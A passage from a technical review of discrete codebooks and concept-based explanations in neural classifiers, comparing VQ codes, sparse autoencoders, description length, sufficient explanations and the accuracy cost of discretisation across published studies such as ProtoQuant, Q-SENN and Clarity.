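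Yu and colleagues used this test on their fitted codebooks, which had 400 codes, and counted how often the predicted label changed as well as measuring the changes in confidence described earlier. For news stories, the label changed in 87.5 per cent of cases for RoBERTa and 35.4 per cent for Llama. Removing the directions therefore affected Llama's answers even though its average confidence changed by only 0.028, perhaps because several labels had nearly equal probabilities. However, plain clustering also changed 35.0 per cent of Llama's labels, so this result gives little support for the learned codes.

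In a comparison of the codes with sparse autoencoders on a Qwen model, the outcome depended on how the autoencoder's features were removed. On toxic comments, removing a code's direction changed confidence by 0.304 on average. Averaging the activations of all tokens that shared a strongest autoencoder feature, then removing the direction of that average, changed confidence by 0.093. Directly switching off the five strongest features changed it by 0.327, slightly more than for the codes.

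Yu and colleagues used three language models to judge plausibility. The models ranked explanations of 600 predictions, and the learned codes had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The judges saw the text, the predicted label and words or sentences associated with each code, so they could judge whether an explanation suited the prediction, but not whether the classifier had used the information.

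*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* presents CLVQ-VAE, which assigns a code to each word's activations in one layer and trains a decoder to predict the activations in a higher layer, such as layers 8 and 12 of RoBERTa. The aim is to avoid representing the same feature repeatedly as the residual stream carries it from layer to layer. The decoder also receives the continuous activations from the lower layer. The researchers expect these to supply fine detail so that the codes can represent broader concepts. But because the decoder can draw on the continuous activations, accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the codes hold the important information.

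To test the codes, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the correct label from the language model's representation of a whole text. They found the word that contributed most to the language model's prediction, removed the direction of its code from the text's representation, and measured the probe's accuracy. Removing the direction of a CLVQ-VAE code reduced accuracy the most in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more often than for any other method, while clustering came first in three. In 8 of 9 combinations, removing the direction of another code, chosen at random from those in use, reduced accuracy less than removing that of the cited code. This partly answers the worry that removing any code would have a similar effect.

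The largest effect was for film reviews in RoBERTa, where the probe's accuracy fell from about 88 per cent to 5.9 per cent. With only two classes, a probe that had lost all information about sentiment would still be right about half the time, whereas reversing this probe's answers would have made it nearly always right. The removal apparently moved the representations to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without deleting the information about sentiment. The direction clearly matters to the probe, but the language model may use the same representation differently.

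The researchers also ran a study with 14 annotators and 19 film-review sentences, about half of which the model had misclassified. For each sentence, annotators saw a word cloud of the words that shared a code with its most influential word, and guessed the model's prediction without seeing the sentence. They were right 78.2 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE's codes and 54.1 per cent with clusters; random guessing would give 50 per cent. Their average confidence was 8.4 out of 10 with the codes and 6.0 with the clusters.

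Each method received 266 guesses, but the annotators agreed so closely on CLVQ-VAE's word clouds that their guesses for it amount to little more than one answer per sentence. The difference is then roughly 15 sentences out of 19 against 10, which is encouraging but not much evidence. Since the annotators never saw the sentences, the study shows that the word clouds often indicate the predicted class, but not that the annotators could tell what in the sentence had led to the prediction.

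### What a code means to its reader

In the network, a code is a numbered vector in the codebook. Readers can interpret it only through examples or a label that someone gives it. In their penguin example, Soria and colleagues added names such as "royal beak" to make the example easy to follow, but the network never produces these names.

Lists of example words can be ambiguous. One film review praised actors for their impressions of Brando and Sharon Stone, but the model wrongly classified it as negative. The word cloud for the relevant code included "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". These words fit both "imitation" and "lack of originality" as labels for the code, and they don't show which is right. The first label identifies what the review is about, while the second suggests that the model mistook praise for criticism.

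The same word can also have different codes in different contexts. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, 28 to 76 per cent of content words had different main codes in texts of different classes. A list of words without their sentences would hide this. Some codes occurred only in texts of one class. If the best label for such a code is "words in negative reviews", citing it to explain a negative prediction is close to repeating the prediction.

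Automatic labelling needs another model, whose errors affect the labels. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the codes in image generators. They point out that the most frequent codes in pictures of a dog may represent the grass or sky around it. They therefore trained a separate classifier to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from the grid of codes, and measured how strongly its prediction depended on the code at each position. This gives a combination of codes for each concept rather than a name for each code. Their best classifier identified the right object 53 per cent of the time, which is far better than chance, but the codes that affect its predictions may not be the ones that a person would associate with the concept or that the generator uses to depict it.

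Canizales and colleagues start from a named concept, such as "harbour", so they do not need to label anything afterwards. They write captions that mention the concept and use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn these into a direction. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's representations and those of the classifier they want to explain. If the map is inaccurate, the direction in the classifier may correspond to something other than harbours.

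A sufficient explanation can still have misleading labels. Suppose the code labelled "cap" in the four-patch example is also active on red berries. An image with berries in the first patch and sky in the last two would get class A whatever the second patch showed, as the explanation "cap, sky, sky" implies. But a reader who took the label literally would wrongly believe that the classifier had detected a bird's head.

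## Whether a larger codebook makes explanations shorter

Explanations that only describe what the network detected generally get shorter as the codebook size K grows, because one code such as "goldfinch" might replace "small", "yellow" and "bird". But an explanation that has to guarantee the class may get longer.

The answer also depends on how we measure length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish parsimony, the number of entities in an explanation, from conciseness, the number of bits it takes to state. They warn that different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently, because counting entities ignores how complex each one is. For codes, parsimony corresponds to explanation length and conciseness to description length.

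### How much a list of codes can convey

If a network activates k of its K codes and their order doesn't matter, the number of different lists it can produce is "K choose k". A single list therefore conveys at most this many bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{K}{k} = \log_2 \frac{K!}{k!\,(K-k)!}$$

Tamkin and colleagues calculated this limit, the capacity of the codebook, for K = 10,000. They rounded up to whole bits and compared the results with ordinary activation vectors:

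| What the network passes on | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 bits |
| 8 codes | 91 bits |
| 100 codes | 804 bits |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 bits |
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 bits |

They conclude that codebooks pass on much less information than even the 4-bit vector. This holds for the codebooks in the table, but perhaps not for the version with 1,024 active codes in each MLP block, spread over 16 codebooks. If each of these had the default size of 10,000 codes, their combined capacity was about 8,900 bits, more than twice that of the 4-bit vector.

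The formula gives the maximum information a code can convey. The codes in Tamkin and colleagues' model of children's stories conveyed less, because the model used a few codes extremely often and many others hardly at all.

A larger codebook does shorten the list of active codes, but it may have to be enormously larger, because lengthening the list adds much more capacity than enlarging the codebook. With 8 active codes out of 10,000, doubling the codebook size K raises the capacity from 91 to about 99 bits, while doubling the number of active codes k raises it to about 168. A network that went from 16 active codes to 8 would need a codebook of about 8 million codes, instead of 10,000, to keep the same capacity.

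### The list and the glossary

Suppose a classifier's explanations have to tell 1,000 kinds of bird apart, and each explanation cites the same number of codes:

| Codebook size (K) | Codes per explanation | Possible lists |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1,820 |
| 64 | 2 | 2,016 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 16 codes, there are only 560 combinations of three, too few to give each of 1,000 classes its own, so each explanation needs a list of four. A codebook of 1,000 codes shortens the list to one, but the reader then has to learn what 1,000 codes mean instead of 16.

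The best codebook depends on how many explanations someone reads. Suppose it takes a minute to learn a code and five seconds to read one in a list. An auditor who learns the whole codebook in advance needs 16 minutes for the smallest and nearly 17 hours for the largest. The largest saves 15 seconds per explanation, so the auditor recovers the extra time only after 3,936 explanations. But someone who wants to understand a single decision can look up codes as they occur, and has to learn four codes with the smallest codebook but one with the largest.

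Codes that the network never selects don't add to the glossary. Tamkin and colleagues' finite-state model had 20 codebooks, one for each attention head and MLP block, with 10,000 codes in each. On their evaluation data, it used 13,855 of the 200,000 codes. A full account of one prediction would list 20 codes, one from each codebook, but its reader might need a glossary of nearly 14,000 entries for a machine with 100 states. Tamkin and colleagues also found that models that started with fewer codes were less accurate than models with more codes than they needed, so the unused codes may have helped during training.

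A small codebook saves work only if each code means the same thing in every list. If the network assigned the foursomes arbitrarily, a reader would have to learn 1,000 foursomes instead of 16 codes. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) call the necessary property independent additivity. The explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. Without this property, a reader of 16 codes might have to learn what each of the 120 pairs means, and then the larger groups.

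In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) face the same trade-off outside classification. Their network explains the change from one image to another as a program, which is a sequence of codes selected by vector quantisation. Each code stands for an operation, such as moving or painting an object. With the codes "left" and "down", a diagonal move takes two steps. A network could learn "left-down" as a single code, which would shorten the program. But it would need a separate code for every such combination, and these codes wouldn't help with combinations that were absent from training.

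To choose the number of steps, the network multiplies the error after k steps by λᵏ, where λ is greater than 1, and picks the k that gives the smallest result. If the error is 0.30 after one step and 0.20 after two, λ = 1.2 gives 0.36 and 0.29, so the program has two steps. With λ = 2, the results are 0.60 and 0.80, so it has one. The penalty depends on the number of steps but does not depend on the size of the codebook, which the researchers fix beforehand. If the codebook is too large, the preference for short programs might encourage the combined codes that the researchers want to avoid.

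### Counting bits instead of codes

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an explanation as a message. The sender transmits the active features of a sparse autoencoder and their strengths, and the receiver uses the autoencoder's dictionary to rebuild the activations. The dictionary has to be sent only once, so on a large dataset it adds little per input, and they leave it out. If k features are active out of a dictionary of K, the description length is at most about

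$$k\,(B + \log_2 K)$$

Here B is the number of bits needed to encode a feature's strength, and log₂ K is the number needed to identify the active feature.

They applied this to a publicly available autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, with K = 25,000 and 65 active features. With B = 7, a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the layer's activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations.

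They also considered the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that k = 1. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is 7 for the strength plus 1,999 for the choice of feature. They seem to have multiplied these two numbers instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, at 1,405, but the corrected figure is well below that of the raw activations instead of far above it.

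The size of the dictionary can't always be ignored. If it had one entry for each of a billion recorded activation vectors, the formula would give only about 37 bits per token, but each entry would be used once and take 5,376 bits to send, so nothing would be saved. A dictionary of 25,000 entries shared among a billion tokens adds only about 0.13 bits to each. But people rarely read enough explanations to spread the work of learning the dictionary so widely. Someone who reads a hundred may spend far more effort learning the features than reading the lists.

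On/off codes have no strength to transmit, so B = 0. The 65 features would then take 950 bits instead of 1,405, a saving of about a third. The saving disappears if the network needs many more on/off codes to convey the same information. By the formula, on/off codes give a shorter description as long as

$$\frac{k_{\text{on/off}}}{k} < 1 + \frac{B}{\log_2 K}$$

In the GPT-2 example, the right-hand side is 1.48, so 96 on/off codes would still be slightly shorter than the 65 continuous features, and 97 would be longer. With a dictionary of a million features, the limit falls to 1.35 times as many codes as continuous features. But the formula overstates the number of bits needed for long lists, because it includes the bits that specify the order of the codes. If we use log₂ of "K choose k" instead, the limit for GPT-2 rises from 96 to 121 codes.

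Nobody has measured how many extra codes this example would need. Quirke and colleagues' binary features reconstructed activations less accurately than the same number of continuous ones, so extra codes would probably offset part of the saving.

### When a shorter list takes more bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a case in which an extra code always shortens the average list but may lengthen the description. Suppose a fruit classifier has the codes "red" and "round", and each applies to half of all fruit. We could add a third code for fruit that is both, and keep the original two for fruit that is only red or only round. The result depends on how often the two properties occur together:

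| Fruit that is both red and round | Codes | Average list | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Red, round | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |
| 25% | Only red, only round, both | 0.75 | 2.43 bits |
| 45% | Red, round | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |
| 45% | Only red, only round, both | 0.55 | 1.57 bits |

If the properties are independent, as in the first two rows, the third code isn't worth having. It shortens the list by a quarter but adds 0.43 bits, because we describe each code separately and ignore that the three codes exclude one another. If the properties usually occur together, the third code reduces both the length of the list and the number of bits. Training that rewards only short lists would add the third code in either case. This may be one reason large autoencoders learn dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

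A longer list can also take fewer bits. Suppose half of all pictures show an animal and half of those animals are birds. With separate codes for "bird" and "other animal", the average list has 0.5 codes and the description takes 1.62 bits. If the network instead has a code for "animal" and adds "bird" only when "animal" is active, the average list grows to 0.75 codes, but the description takes only 1.5 bits because it can omit the "bird" code when there is no animal.

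These examples use assumed frequencies, but Ayonrinde and colleagues measured frequencies in autoencoders of different widths, which they trained on images of handwritten digits. They compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, reduced the precision of the feature strengths until the error began to rise, and calculated the description length from how often each feature took each value. Very wide autoencoders with few active features learned features close to whole digits from the dataset, while narrow ones with many active features learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between the two, whose features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

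We would expect this pattern if the list of codes and the choice of codes both add to the length of a description. But the researchers judged the features by eye, and they were describing images rather than a classifier's decisions. Strokes may be the most compact way to describe an image of a 7 without being the best way to explain why a network mistook it for a 1.

### Citing groups of features

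Another way to shorten the list is to let one entry stand for a group of related features. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the directions in activation space into blocks. When a block is active, the activation can lie anywhere in the space spanned by its directions, so the message names the block and then gives a position within it. With G blocks and k of them active, the description length is

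$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{position}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

The residual is what the blocks don't reconstruct, and N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. If there are 8,192 blocks of four directions each and eight blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes 89 bits. A sparse autoencoder with the same 32,768 directions and 32 of them active needs 362 bits to identify its active features. It can also represent combinations that the blocks don't allow, so the blocks' shorter code is only worthwhile if features occur in groups.

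Larger blocks leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to transmit, so there should be a best size. Fel and colleagues looked for it in DINOv3, a large image network. They degraded its activations in steps and found that classification hardly suffered until about a fifth of the variance was lost. They then allowed each method to lose that much and compared description lengths. Blocks took fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks given 16 dimensions still used about three on average. These measurements come from one network and concern its activations rather than its decisions.

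Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. Sparse autoencoder features divided up the orientations in much the same way. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for curves of every orientation and whose position indicated the angle. An explanation could therefore cite this block instead of one of many curve features, and readers would have fewer terms to learn.

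The position is continuous, which is a drawback for anyone who wants exact explanations. We could make it discrete by dividing the circle into 12 ranges, each with its own code, but then the glossary would have 12 entries again. These would be easier to learn than 12 unrelated codes, because the reader could think of them as the hours on a clock. The number of codes alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a codebook is to learn.

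### Why sufficient explanations can get longer

An explanation that guarantees the class must also account for codes that the image doesn't contain. The four-patch bird image from the previous section had the codes cap, wing, sky, sky. Its total score was 4, and its shortest sufficient explanations cited three patches. The lowest-scoring code was "foot", at −2. Suppose we add a fifth code, "beak", which scores −4, and change nothing else.

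The image contains no beak, but any uncited patch could now be a beak. If we cite the cap, the wing and one sky patch, a beak in the remaining patch lowers the total to 0, which is no longer positive. If we cite the cap and both sky patches, the worst-case total is −1. The only sufficient explanation now is all four patches.

Enlarging the codebook can't make the shortest sufficient explanation shorter, and it may make it longer. Every arrangement of the old codes is still possible, and the new codes add more arrangements. A set of codes that fixes the class across all of these arrangements must also have fixed it across the old ones. This is a theorem and holds for any classifier, however it combines its codes, provided that the image keeps its codes and the classifier treats arrangements of the old codes as it did before.

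When scores add up, we can also say exactly which new codes do the damage. If T is the image's total score, sᵢ the score of patch i and m the lowest score in the codebook, we can leave a set U of patches uncited only if

$$\sum_{i \in U} (s_i - m) < T$$

With "foot" as the worst code, leaving out a sky risks a drop of 2 and leaving out the wing risks a drop of 3, both less than the total of 4. With "beak", the smallest possible drop is 4. A new code "twig" with a score of −1 would change nothing, because "foot" would still be the worst code.

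In practice, people don't usually add a code and leave the rest of the classifier alone. They retrain it with a larger codebook, and retraining can change the scores of the old codes or give the image a new code. Suppose the retrained classifier has a code "black cap" that scores +7 and assigns it to the first patch:

| Codes added to the original four | K | Total for the image | Lowest score | Shortest sufficient explanation |
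|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | −2 | 3 codes |
| Twig (−1) | 5 | 4 | −2 | 3 codes |
| Beak (−4) | 5 | 4 | −4 | 4 codes |
| Black cap (+7) | 5 | 8 | −2 | 1 code |
| Beak and black cap | 6 | 8 | −4 | 3 codes |

A codebook of five codes can thus lead to an explanation of one, three or four codes. More specific codes shorten the explanation when they are strong evidence for the image's class, but lengthen it when they could be strong evidence against that class in a part of the image the explanation hasn't mentioned.

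### Explanation lengths in practice

The best measurements of sufficient explanations built from a fixed vocabulary come from Canizales and colleagues, who erase named concepts. Their tests cannot introduce a new concept, such as a beak, but with a larger vocabulary a sufficient explanation must still hold under more erasures. If erasing one concept left all the others unchanged, adding concepts to the vocabulary could never shorten the shortest sufficient explanation of a given classifier's decision.

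A vocabulary can also be too small to explain anything. If erasing every concept in it leaves the class unchanged, the empty list counts as sufficient. Canizales and colleagues therefore measured how often erasing the whole vocabulary changed an image's class. When they used CLIP itself as the classifier, with 50 concepts, the class changed for 87.5 per cent of images under one method of erasure but for less than half under the other two. With 150 concepts, it changed for at least 75 per cent under all three. Larger vocabularies did better still, but they made the search for explanations take too long, so the researchers settled on 150 to 300 concepts, depending on the classifier.

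Most of the explanations they found cited eight concepts or fewer, a length people handled well in earlier work. For a ship, "harbour" alone could be enough. Soria and colleagues needed hundreds of pairs for most of their prototype networks, but the two results aren't comparable, because erasing concepts is a much weaker test than allowing every possible value.

The figure of eight may also be too low. Canizales and colleagues pooled the results of several search methods, one of which looked only for explanations of one or two concepts. They also weighted each explanation by the share of images it applied to, which favours short ones. A vocabulary of 300 concepts contains 44,850 pairs but about 4.5 million triples, so a given triple is likely to appear in fewer images than a given pair.

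The searches assumed that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. To test this, Canizales and colleagues took sets of concepts that had passed their quick check and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the classifier and the class. Where it changed, the original set wasn't sufficient in the strict sense. The shortest strictly sufficient explanation can't be shorter than the shortest set that passes the quick check, so strict explanations could be longer than the ones they reported. Canizales and colleagues prove that contrastive explanations don't have this problem, because the quick check and the full definition identify the same minimal contrastive sets even if the assumption is false.

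A single image can also have many short explanations. For cars that one network classified correctly, the most productive search found an average of 548 sufficient explanations per image. But ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the images of a given kind, so an analyst who wants to know how the network recognises cars in general may only need to read a short list.

None of these studies shows how explanation length changes with codebook size K. Canizales and colleagues used different vocabulary sizes for different classifiers, so any effect of vocabulary size can't be separated from differences between the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues trained finite-state models with codebooks of 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 codes, but they also changed the number of active codes, and they compared the models' accuracy rather than explanation length. A direct test would be to train the same bird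 classifier with 16, 64 and 512 codes and compute the shortest sufficient explanation for each decision on the same set of photographs. The classifiers would also need to have similar accuracy, since one that gives every bird the same label needs no codes to explain its decisions.

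## How much accuracy discretisation costs

Restricting a classifier to a finite codebook can improve its accuracy when training data is limited, but it can't raise the best accuracy the classifier could reach with unlimited data. Some image classifiers with large codebooks come within about a percentage point of the accuracy of the continuous networks they started from. Accuracy has fallen far more when researchers limited classifiers to a few codes per class without retraining them.

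### The best achievable accuracy

Vuong gives a theoretical result for networks that represent each input by one code. Let σ assign each input x to one of K codes, and let f turn each code into a prediction. If y(x) is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error, the lowest achievable loss is

$$\epsilon^*_K = \min_{\sigma,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(y(x),\, f(c_{\sigma(x)})\big)\big]$$

The lemma states that

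$$\epsilon^*_K \ge \epsilon^*_{K+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon^*_K \to 0 \ \text{ as } K \to \infty$$

A network with K + 1 codes can leave one unused and do exactly what a network with K codes does, so its best loss is never higher. A continuous network can likewise reproduce any codebook, so its best loss is no higher than a discrete network's.

The lemma assumes that every input has one correct answer, that data are unlimited, and that the encoder and the predictor can compute any function. Under these assumptions, the restriction does almost no harm to a classifier, because the encoder can give each class its own code. The loss reaches zero once there are as many codes as classes. With 50 codes, one active at a time, and 200 equally common species, accuracy can't exceed 25 per cent, but activating two codes at once gives 1,225 combinations, more than enough for all the species. If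 a real classifier with a larger codebook loses accuracy, the likely causes are a limited encoder, limited data or codes that it learned for some other purpose.

When data are scarce, a small codebook can help because it gives the network fewer ways to fit accidents of the training set. Vuong divides the error into two parts. One part remains even if every input gets the most suitable code, and the other arises when the encoder picks a less suitable one. For the second part, the training error and the true error differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

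$$L\,K\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log|\mathcal{F}| + 1}{N}}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, L the largest possible loss, and |F| the number of encoders training can choose from. Doubling K doubles this bound, so the same guarantee takes four times as many examples. A real network may need far fewer. The result also requires a bounded loss that behaves like a distance, which excludes cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise.

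Vuong tested the trade-off with a program that learned to navigate a 10-by-10 grid from noisy images. With 3,000 or 10,000 training samples, it did better with discrete codes than with continuous vectors, but with enough samples the continuous vectors did best. Larger codebooks did better than smaller ones at 10,000 samples, so scarce data don't always favour the smallest codebook. Peng and colleagues' image classifiers gained most from coarse codes when labels were scarce. Vuong's grid, however, has only 100 cells for the codes to recover, and most photographs don't come from so few hidden states.

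### A codebook on a frozen image network

The table compares the accuracy of ProtoQuant, the partly discrete design by Janusz and colleagues, with that of the original frozen networks on ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower):

| Dataset | Network | Original | ProtoQuant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | −3.0 |
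| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | −1.3 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | −0.6 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | −2.0 |
| CUB-200 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | −0.8 |
| CUB-200 | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0 |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 95.4% | +2.6 |
| Flowers | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1% | 97.0% | −0.1 |
| Flowers | DeiT-Small | 96.4% | 95.0% | −1.4 |

These losses are small, but they don't measure the cost of full discretisation, because ProtoQuant's new class-predicting layer receives a continuous score for each code. Janusz and colleagues also ran a stricter test with ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB-200. They replaced the vector at each image position with its nearest code and passed the codes to the original class-predicting layer, without retraining that layer:

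| Codebook size (K) | Nearest codes, original layer | Continuous scores, new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.61% | 86.04% |
| 1,000 | 86.62% | 86.92% |
| 4,000 | 87.41% | 87.67% |
| 32,000 | 87.65% | 87.75% |
| 64,000 | 87.89% | 87.72% |
| 128,000 | 87.79% | 87.44% |

Full discretisation lowers accuracy from the original 88.4 per cent by 3.8 points with 500 codes, 1.0 with 4,000 and 0.5 with 64,000. The loss at 500 codes probably arises because Janusz and colleagues trained the codebook to approximate the network's vectors without using the species labels. A small codebook may therefore merge patches that look alike but belong to different species. Lack of capacity can't explain the loss, because the network passes on 49 codes per image, which can carry hundreds of bits, and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8.

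The largest codebooks are of little use to a reader. The training set has about 6,000 photographs, or 294,000 patches, so a codebook of 128,000 codes has only two or three patches per code. Janusz and colleagues suspect that such codes capture peculiarities of single images.

With 500 codes, the new layer beat the original by 1.4 points, and the paper suggests that the codebook filtered out irrelevant detail. But the new layer also used continuous scores and was trained with this codebook, and either advantage could explain the difference.

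Limiting the number of codes linked to each class costs much more, unless the codes can adapt. Janusz and colleagues kept only the codes with the largest weights for each class and measured accuracy before and after further training:

| Codes per class | Without further training | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.76% | – |
| 50 | 85.12% | – |
| 20 | 77.48% | – |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
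| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

With ten codes per class, discretisation lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, and further training reduced the loss to 1.7 points. With one code per class, only 182 codes remained for the 200 species after training. Species that share a code can't be told apart, which by itself would limit accuracy to about 91 per cent. Accuracy was actually 42 per cent, which suggests that a single code learned from patches is seldom a reliable sign of a species.

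ProtoQuant's predictions were also fairly stable in a test that alters an image outside the region highlighted by a code's explanation, using changes likely to disturb the classifier. Accuracy fell by 0.35 points with DeiT-Small and 1.73 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 2.6 to 16.5 points for the other prototype networks tested. The codes' scores fell by only 0.07 per cent with DeiT-Small, but by 6.80 per cent with ConvNeXt-Tiny, more than the 3.40 per cent for TesNet, an older network.

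The codebook may not explain this stability. Janusz and colleagues partly credit the frozen network and didn't test a version that lacked only the codebook. InfoDisent, which has no codebook, had almost equally stable scores (0.11 per cent) but lost 16.5 points of accuracy, so a stable score for one code evidently doesn't guarantee a stable prediction.

### Discrete links between features and classes

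A classifier can also keep continuous features and discretise their links to the classes. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) links each class to an average of five features from a pool of 50. Each link is either positive or negative, all links have the same strength, and features not linked to a class are neutral for it. A dog class, for example, might have a positive link to a feature for four legs and a negative link to one for cat-like faces.

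To build the network, the researchers train an ordinary classifier, select 50 features and keep the strongest links. They set these links to equal strength, retrain the features with the links fixed, and repeat the process four times. The features remain continuous, but equal links encourage them to behave like on/off features. If two species have the same positive link to a feature, a higher activation raises both scores equally, so it can't help tell them apart.

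To check this, Norrenbrock and colleagues counted how many features had activations that fell into exactly two clusters. On CUB, 80 per cent did, against 53 per cent without equal links and 15 per cent in an ordinary network. Even these features can vary within each cluster, so they are not codes in the strict sense. With ResNet-50, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Q-SENN |
|---|---|---|
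| CUB (birds) | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Aircraft | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| TravelingBirds | 39.4% | 67.3% |

TravelingBirds pairs each species with a particular background in training but not in testing. The ordinary network relied heavily on the backgrounds, while Q-SENN was less able to learn them. A restriction can therefore improve accuracy when it keeps a classifier from using an unreliable shortcut.

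Equal strengths don't explain the small losses on the other datasets. Letting only the strengths vary lowered accuracy on CUB slightly, from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent, but raised it on TravelingBirds from 67.3 to 70.0 per cent. The number of features had a clearer effect on accuracy for birds. In a separate test with smaller, cropped photographs, increasing the number of features from 50 to 202 raised accuracy from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent, still with five links per class.

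Comparing a model's accuracy with a baseline from another paper can be misleading. Janusz and colleagues list Q-SENN's 85.9 per cent on CUB under a ResNet-50 baseline of 84.5 per cent, so Q-SENN appears to have gained accuracy. But Norrenbrock and colleagues got the Q-SENN result with images of 448 by 448 pixels instead of 224 by 224, and their own baseline was 86.7 per cent, 0.8 points higher than Q-SENN.

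Q-SENN's successor, *QPM* (2025), further narrows the accuracy gap to the ordinary network. It assigns five features to each class, and each link between a feature and a class is either present or absent. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing more than five features per class brings no significant gain on the datasets used to evaluate QPM. It also reports that one feature often responds to several unrelated things. On a mixture of bird and car photographs, some features served both bird and car classes.

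They therefore split each feature into separate concepts without retraining the network, and linked each class only to the concepts it needed. They then measured how many classes the classifier had to list for the right one to be included at a chosen rate. For a rate of 88 per cent on ImageNet, the split version needed lists only 66 per cent as long. Sharing features between unrelated classes had apparently made QPM's predictions worse, even though five features per class were enough.

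### Hard and soft concepts

The natural baseline for a model with hard concepts is the same model with soft ones. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with 100 random concepts, accuracy was 78.3 per cent with hard concepts and 92.4 per cent with soft ones. However, the soft model's extra 14 points did not depend on anything that could be named in an explanation.

When concepts are ambiguous, an accuracy gap can also arise because a single yes or no discards useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues recovered this information by averaging repeated hard predictions. Averages of soft predictions scored even higher on all their datasets, and they attribute this to leakage. The accuracy gap alone doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing leakage and how much from discarding useful information.

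### Accuracy gained from the wrong concepts

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied what they call flexibility, a model's ability to gain accuracy by using concepts that don't match the image. For each image, their models switch each concept on or off for the class predictor, but the concepts left on keep continuous scores. Some models get these scores from a predictor trained on human annotations, and others get them from CLIP, which compares the image with the concept's name.

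They combine three quantities into one score, which they call Clarity. Sparsity S is the share of concepts that are inactive, precision P is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present, and A is class accuracy:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so one very low value pulls down the whole score. The table shows four models on CUB, which has 312 concepts. ℓ₀ and Bernoulli are two ways of training the on/off choice, and the number of active concepts follows from the reported sparsity:

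| Source of scores | On/off choice | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ₀ | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ₀ | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model uses about 51 concepts per image, of which annotators had marked only about eight. The model with the highest Clarity uses about 11, roughly half of them correct, and is 5.7 points less accurate. With the trained predictor, reducing the number of active concepts from 49 to 11 lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points.

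Clarity, the combined score, can hide such trade-offs. Under the full formula, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scores about 0.71, nearly the same as the 0.72 of Panousis and Marcos's best model, although the ordinary model is 16 points less accurate and 12 points more precise. Panousis and Marcos report 0.63 for the ordinary model, but that figure matches a version of the formula without sparsity.

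They also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. People's average confidence in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). Confidence tended to fall as accuracy rose (−0.47), though with so few models this could easily be chance.

### Where the loss comes from

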